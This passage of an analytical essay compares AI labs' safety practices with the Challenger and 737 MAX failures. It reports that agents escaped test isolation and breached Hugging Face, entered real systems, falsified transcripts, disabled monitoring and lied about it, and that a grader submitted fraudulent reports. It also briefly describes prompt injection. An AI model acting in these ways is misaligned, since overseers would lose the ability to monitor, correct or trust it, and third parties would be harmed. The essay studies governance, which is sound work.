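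The hindsight defense is reasonable for the first messages in May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Among millions of runs, staff could easily have overlooked the note or dismissed it as a curiosity. The defense is weaker for late June, because on-call staff did not need to know about the Hugging Face break-in to see that isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network.

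OpenAI also says that the software it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitoring better at catching this kind of behavior, so the software would probably perform worse against something new.

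### Weeks instead of years

NASA had more than eight years between its engineers' first objections to the booster joint and the loss of Challenger. OpenAI had about six and a half weeks between the late-May observation and the breach. People had less time to get used to the anomaly, but a worried employee also had less time to reach someone who could act. After the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had only four days, so a monthly safety review would probably have come too late.

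OpenAI also disclosed its role quickly, on 21 July, the day after it made the connection, whereas Boeing took 12 days after the Lion Air crash to describe MCAS to airlines. However, OpenAI's original announcement (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the warnings of May and June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI revealed the earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August, and that its report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents.

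The company was less open about another incident. Starting in mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks before Reuters reported them in September. It said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers then found signs of the agents on at least 12 more websites, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

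Resembling other incidents is a poor reason to keep an incident quiet, because outsiders would need to see the repetition to tell a pattern from an accident. OpenAI conceded that it needed standards for deciding what to share, and later that month it published six incidents under a new, voluntary disclosure framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

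OpenAI delayed its own work after the breach, which is the strongest evidence that it took the breach seriously. It shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also delayed its next model, Astra. By contrast, Boeing kept delivering MAXs after the first crash, and NASA stopped flying only after losing Challenger's crew.

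### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI's technical report calls the breach "an outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and contact between agents. The blog post calls it a "warning shot". Both could be accurate, but an outlier might require fixing only one kind of test, while a warning shot calls for changes wherever agents have access to tools. FAA officials faced a similar choice when they called the Lion Air crash a "one-off".

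METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had published a broader warning in May. It had examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, on terms that let any company withdraw without explanation. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make one that was hard to shut down, but it expected doing so to become substantially easier within months.

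METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that wished to remain anonymous. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone about it. The list can't show how common such behavior is, because METR chose the most interesting examples from its tests and otherwise relied on what companies had told it or the public. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more.

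After the Hugging Face breach, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In aviation, NASA already runs a confidential incident reporting system, and the NTSB investigates accidents independently.

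Other developers found similar incidents when they looked. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs from its past cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had entered real systems belonging to three organizations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The models did not need to break out, so these cases are weaker evidence than OpenAI's about whether agents will defeat the controls around them. Axios reported that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

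Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. It attributes the omission to how it searched so many records. A company with no known incidents may therefore have had some that it failed to find.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day it made its discovery, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI's on-call staff had made the opposite choice on 27 June, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because Anthropic knew that its models had entered other organizations' systems and had just seen what happened at Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's newer models stopped its own attack once it concluded that the target was real.

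Separately, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most were from May or June, the same weeks as the warnings before the breach. The four most recently published cases all took place in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It therefore did not know about these three when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

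In one of these cases, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Another AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently mark this as a problem. In a case from October, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. Such a grader is a poor independent check because it can share the faults of the models it assesses.

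The nineteen cases involved different tasks and websites, so it is hard to dismiss the Hugging Face breach as the result of one badly designed test. OpenAI's combination of causes may explain why that incident became so large, while the underlying behavior was more common. Still, nineteen is a small number compared with the millions of runs that OpenAI reviewed after the breach, and part of the increase comes from looking harder.

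METR reported that no agent in its list of 44 incidents had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, and that routine monitoring could therefore have caught all the incidents "if applied". In July, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring of models' reasoning to the tests that led to the breach. In October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring itself. One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress them. The other removed a monitor while moving a program to a new system, then told the user that it had not.

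OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly without meaning to escape supervision. NASA had accepted a similarly harmless explanation for its damaged seals, blaming the putty. But OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and was building evaluations to test whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

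## Have AI developers loosened their safety rules under competition?

NASA recorded its changing view of the O-rings in signed documents, and AI developers publish their safety rules. Anthropic released the first safety framework in September 2023. Another 11 companies had followed by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the earliest. Anthropic and OpenAI date each version and explain their main changes, so outsiders can check when a company changed a limit and what reason it gave.

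### The case that developers are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, a September 2026 paper by Emilio Barkett and three colleagues, argues on uneven evidence that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are now at work in AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weak independent oversight.

Barkett and colleagues attribute production pressure in AI to rivalry between companies and between the United States and China. They say this pressure has shifted the burden of proof onto people who urge caution, as it did at NASA. The NASA claim rests on testimony from people who were on the call before the Challenger launch. For the AI claim, they cite four works, three of which came out in 2018 or earlier, before any developer had a safety framework. One of the four, *Racing to the Precipice*, uses game theory, which can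 explain why a company might cut corners but can't show that one did.

They argue that each model released without catastrophe gives false assurance, making it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. This is plausible, but a footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly warns against that inference, saying that new risks may call for significant safeguards even against harms that have never happened.

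Their main evidence of structural secrecy is that safety researchers have resigned in public. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But as an executive who ran the company's alignment work, Leike was well placed to tell its leaders what he thought. His complaint is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of information failing to reach its leaders.

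The argument about oversight is stronger. Developers write their own rules, run most of the tests and judge the results, which resembles Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues' word "erosion" fits less well, because AI developers never had a regulator like the FAA that could be weakened, and the law now requires more of them than it did in 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to explain how its practices align with new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

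Barkett and colleagues concede that they cannot prove their case, because the full evidence of normalization exists only after a disaster. They also say that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They think awareness won't help unless the organization changes, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### A test that uses the revisions

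They propose a way to distinguish normalization of deviance from learning. A company that is learning would revise its rules after new safety information emerges, and its thresholds would become stricter or more precise. A company that is normalizing deviance would revise its rules after competitive events, its language would become more permissive, and its clauses about adjusting to rivals would become more entrenched. They leave the test to future work.

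Dates alone can't show whether competition led a company to loosen its rules, because AI companies release models so often. If rivals released important models at random, one every 20 days on average, any date would have a 78 percent chance of falling within 30 days after a release (1 − *e*^(−30/20)). OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download, and one day before OpenAI released its own o3 model. The timing of these releases doesn't establish why OpenAI changed the rules.

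The companies' changes and the reasons they gave for them are more informative. The table draws on OpenAI's framework, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which runs to July 2026.

| Date | Company | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Frequent tests crowded out better ones | Looser |
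| April 2025 | OpenAI | No allowance for rivals | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival would already have raised the risk | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Other policies cover it | It doesn't fit a new definition of severe harm | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reports on what a model can do | Also reports on how well the safeguards work | Models will soon be able to cause severe harm | Stricter |
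| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Need not stop any insider with access to the systems that run the model | Such theft adds little to the risk | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if it can't keep risks acceptable | Pause only if it has a clear lead or rivals are equally careful | Rivals would carry on | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months | Openness about its decisions | Stricter |
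| April 2026 | Anthropic | The company chooses outside reviewers | A separate trust can request a review and approves the reviewers | None given | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees do | Sensitive information and a growing staff | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of the work it considered riskiest | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for its stronger models | The Hugging Face breach and a more dangerous new model | Stricter |

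Six of these ten changes loosened a rule, but the count means little because it weights a testing deadline the same as a pledge to pause.

Practice can also change in ways the texts don't show. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and it could relax its idea of "sufficiently" without changing the wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be.

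### Permission to match a careless rival

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause about rivals. Before relaxing a safeguard, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

There is some logic to this, because OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing help that a criminal can get from another company's model. But the least careful company then helps to set the standard for the rest. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because ten developers could each honestly say that their own change added little risk, even if the ten changes together added a lot. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

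Anthropic already had a similar clause, which has grown with each major version of its policy. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it extended the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was still a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), but by February 2026 it had become the main argument for rewriting the policy. This is what Barkett and colleagues predict for a company that is normalizing deviance.

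### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protection against theft by the best-equipped governments moved to its recommendations for the industry.

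Anthropic attributed the changes to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. In a post about the changes, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. It also cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" and reports that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

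Anthropic itself states that competition had an influence here, so readers don't have to infer it from dates. But the company was reacting to what it expected, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Yet the decision doesn't fit Vaughan's account of NASA well. The shuttle's managers came to believe that the joint was safe enough to fly. Anthropic says that AI could pose unacceptable risks, and it promises to say so when its own models pose significant ones, even if rivals' models would pose them anyway. A company that accepts a danger because it expects others to create it regardless still recognizes the danger. The test that Barkett and colleagues propose doesn't cover this case, because it allows only for learning and normalization.

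Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have triggered a pause. They note that the company kept all its existing protections. But they also argue that the pledge made it more embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and that an actual pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

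They also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and must raise them only if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. As a result, uncertainty about rivals, which used to be a reason for caution, is now a reason to carry on.

Anthropic's experience also supports binding rules. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original purpose of such policies was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. This seems to have worked, since Anthropic credits the old requirements with pushing it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It now hopes to get the same effect from public goals that it calls nonbinding. By April 2026 it had met two of them, but one was only to launch some research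 projects and the other was to finish an internal report.

### Limits that moved as models approached them

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it published a new policy that extended the interval to six months. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety buffer its rules mentioned, and the new policy replaced that buffer with informal estimates. These are small examples of a company relaxing a limit after breaching it. Anthropic's explanation, that rushing makes tests worse, is reasonable, and outsiders know about the lapses because the company reported them.

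The change in May 2025 mattered more. Anthropic's next level of protection, ASL-3, included security against theft of its models. On 14 May the company narrowed this to exclude theft by any insider who had access to the systems that process a model, or who could request such access. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons.

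Anthropic argued that many people were more likely to misuse such a model by tricking the public version than by stealing a copy, so a few employees hardly affected the risk. This argument counts against normalization because it addresses the hazard. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before it had to meet the standard.

Another threshold concerned AI that can do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of progress into a single year.

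Anthropic redefined the higher threshold in April and again in July. The July definition depends on whether the overall pace of AI research has increased. If research would have slowed to half its former speed without AI, and AI's help restores the old speed, then AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic says that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate, and that the idea has been hard to define.

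Of the changes in the frameworks, this sequence comes closest to loosening a standard as the evidence approaches it. Anthropic dropped the duty to show that the risk was acceptable, but it replaced part of what it removed. It published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, although the old rule did not require one, and the new policy requires regular reports on all its public models.

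### Rules that became stricter

Anthropic has also applied stronger safeguards before it had proof they were needed. Under its 2025 policy, the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. Anthropic says it did this when tests for biological risk gave ambiguous results. By contrast, Lund and Boisjoly recalled that on the night before Challenger's launch, they had to prove it was unsafe to launch.

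The April 2026 changes gave more power to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults about its policy. The trust can now request an external review of a risk report, and the company needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. This gave the company no obvious competitive advantage.

OpenAI's changes of August 2026 were the most burdensome. OpenAI made them after the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" for hacking, the highest danger level in the company's framework. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by its models, and more evidence of good behavior throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)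 reported that many Astra and hacking-related projects remained paused until they could meet the new security standard.

This counts as learning under the test, because the rules became stricter after new safety information and the change hindered the company's own research. But part of that information came from an accident, and NASA also tightened its rules after losing Challenger.

The Astra case also shows how hard it is to write a stopping rule in advance. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached it, and 11 days later it announced that it would revise the framework. In the meantime it continued some of Astra's training under its strictest new controls. That may satisfy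 the rule, if those controls are good enough to count as the required safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leaders decide whether they are, after hearing from an internal advisory group.

### Testing time and staff accounts

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI's explanation in the framework was that it could now improve its models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check them.

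Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since a computer can run in an hour what once took a team a week. Judging whether it is worse would require comparing how many dangerous abilities the shorter and longer tests each revealed. The framework does reflect some concern for the schedule, because it asks the advisory group to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

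Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help people with dangerous biology. It says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This is more specific evidence of production pressure than a complaint about haste, because the company is using the right test but releasing new models faster than the test can produce results.

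Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the accounts of former employees with the dates of policy changes. Besides Leike, they name Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and William Saunders, who testified to the Senate that September. They say several such accounts describe standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible harm. Their agreement carries some weight because these people saw the companies from inside. But people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, and former colleagues who knew of each other's complaints are not independent witnesses. All three left before most of the changes in the table, so their accounts can't explain those changes.

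### A known weakness that vendors keep shipping

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI vendors had come to accept a known weakness in their agents because no large loss had followed. The weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Developers knew about the problem and had no reliable fix, but according to Rehberger, vendors kept selling agents with more access to people's files and accounts.

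This resembles the O-ring story more closely than most of the framework changes do, because vendors ship the same known fault in each new product, and the lack of a disaster makes the next release easier to justify. The comparison could still be wrong. Vendors may have accepted the fault because they limited the damage it could do, for instance by making an agent ask its user before it sends money or deletes files.

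Evidence of such limits would count against Rehberger's argument, especially if outside testers attacked the products and found that a hijacked agent could do little harm. A low success rate for attacks would be less reassuring. If one attempt in 1,000 works, an attacker who sends 10,000 emails can expect to succeed about ten times. The lack of a large loss is weaker evidence still, because attackers choose when to strike and have more reason to do so once agents control more that is worth stealing.

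## Who can stop an AI developer, and has anyone done so?

Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX until the FAA had certified it, but no US law requires an AI company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. Regulators elsewhere have more power. The European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act, and in 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks in a dispute over personal data. But companies that have held back a model because it might be dangerous have generally made that decision themselves.

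### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's dangers and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The board can reverse their decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google DeepMind's framework mentions several internal councils that may review the company's plans for dangerous models, but doesn't make clear which one makes the final decision.

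Any employee can object. OpenAI promises in its framework to investigate reports that the company has violated the framework. California law requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger. The developer must also update them every month on its response and brief its directors at least once a quarter.

The company therefore has to answer such an objection, but it can keep working in the meantime and can decide that the objector is wrong. Thiokol also answered Boisjoly by setting up the team he had asked for, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

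### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited in two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days on site in late July, but OpenAI had them back twice in August after they raised questions about its data and pointed out gaps, for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

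OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to how the agents had behaved between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers could therefore study how about 700 agents came to join the attack, but not why OpenAI's staff had let the test continue on 27 June, which an accident investigator would also want to know.

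OpenAI could redact almost anything not already public, and it allowed the researchers to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. The researchers say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

There was also so much evidence that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, OpenAI's agents had falsified part of the record by making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsified parts were small, but they made the transcripts less reliable than a flight recorder, which crash investigators can normally trust.

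In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, investigators who need a developer's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism, and no redaction rule can remove that conflict.

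### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

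On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety argument as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

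METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR more access after the first of these criticisms. This is evidence against the pattern in which an assessor depends on the company it assesses, because METR had criticized Anthropic without being punished for it.

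*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but those examiners work for an agency that can give the banks orders.

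### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. In November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, or that training rewards them for it.
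- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including anything that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and cheating.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether it got it. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full findings.

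That restriction matters because an internal model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar model misbehaving, the committee would learn about it, but the public would not.

Apollo's staff can talk to a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to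 deepen its relationships with the assessors.

These limits could hide the kind of gap that OpenAI had in July between what its on-call staff knew and what its leaders knew. An assessor is most likely to find such a gap by talking to people not on a list, or by reading what they wrote to each other at the time.

Even so, having outside evaluators work inside a company is a big improvement on the older practice of testing a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is clearly true of the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release.

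### Compared with Boeing's representatives

| | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | From Boeing | METR's policy is to take none | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Standard they apply | Federal regulations | Anthropic's policy and METR's judgment | Transluce's judgment |
| Who gets the findings | The FAA | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions; a board committee gets everything |
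| Power to refuse approval | Yes, on the FAA's behalf | No | No |
| Who can end the arrangement | The FAA | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The AI assessors are more independent than Boeing's representatives because they can publish their findings and the companies don't pay their salaries. When one of those representatives questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the question stayed inside Boeing until after two crashes, whereas METR could have published such a concern in a report.

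Boeing's representatives could refuse to sign, and Boeing could not sell the plane without the necessary approvals. METR can only hope that its findings embarrass a developer into stopping. Its assessors also risk losing the access they need for their work if they upset an AI company, whereas representatives who upset Boeing risked their careers.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting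 in 2028.

California's law covers four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
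4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth could apply. It might have applied because the agents falsified transcripts and OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could have argued that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. OpenAI therefore probably didn't have to report the breach, though a regulator could have disagreed. New York has amended its law to follow California's closely, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference.

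OpenAI disclosed the breach promptly anyway. The larger gap is that these laws cover little of what came before the breach, because the agents' earlier escapes injured nobody. In aviation, pilots report similar near misses to NASA.

### When developers have stopped themselves

OpenAI's costly pause in training came only after the breach, and it was fairly short. By early September OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

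OpenAI's next decision is better evidence that a warning can stop a release before anything goes wrong. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool the following month. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the company withheld the model because it was worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorized and at reporting what it had done.

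No customer had been harmed, and Jain, unlike Thiokol's engineers, did not have to prove that a disaster would happen. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for the delay as well as a safety one. And if each model is judged only against the previous one, any fault that OpenAI tolerates in one release becomes the standard for the next. The delay was again short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

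In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but was unsure how much better it was in practice at finding them, so Anthropic had acted on a danger that was still partly uncertain. Two months later, it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

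In each case the developer delayed or changed a release instead of abandoning the technology. A working safety process should usually lead to that result, so the short delays are not a sign of failure. But these cases don't show what a developer would do if a problem took two years to fix, as NASA's booster joint would have.

### Staff who object

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear executives will put profit first.

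OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. It added that it had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that employees are worried.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are at companies with thousands of employees, especially since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But their fears match what some of their leaders say openly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer. He also argued that the best reason to train smarter models quickly is to build defenses against dangerous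 AI. Kahn calls this argument circular, and it does at least give developers more reason to keep going as the danger grows.

The models that employees fear are still unreleased, so the article is partly evidence of restraint. It is less reassuring about internal use, which led to the Hugging Face breach.

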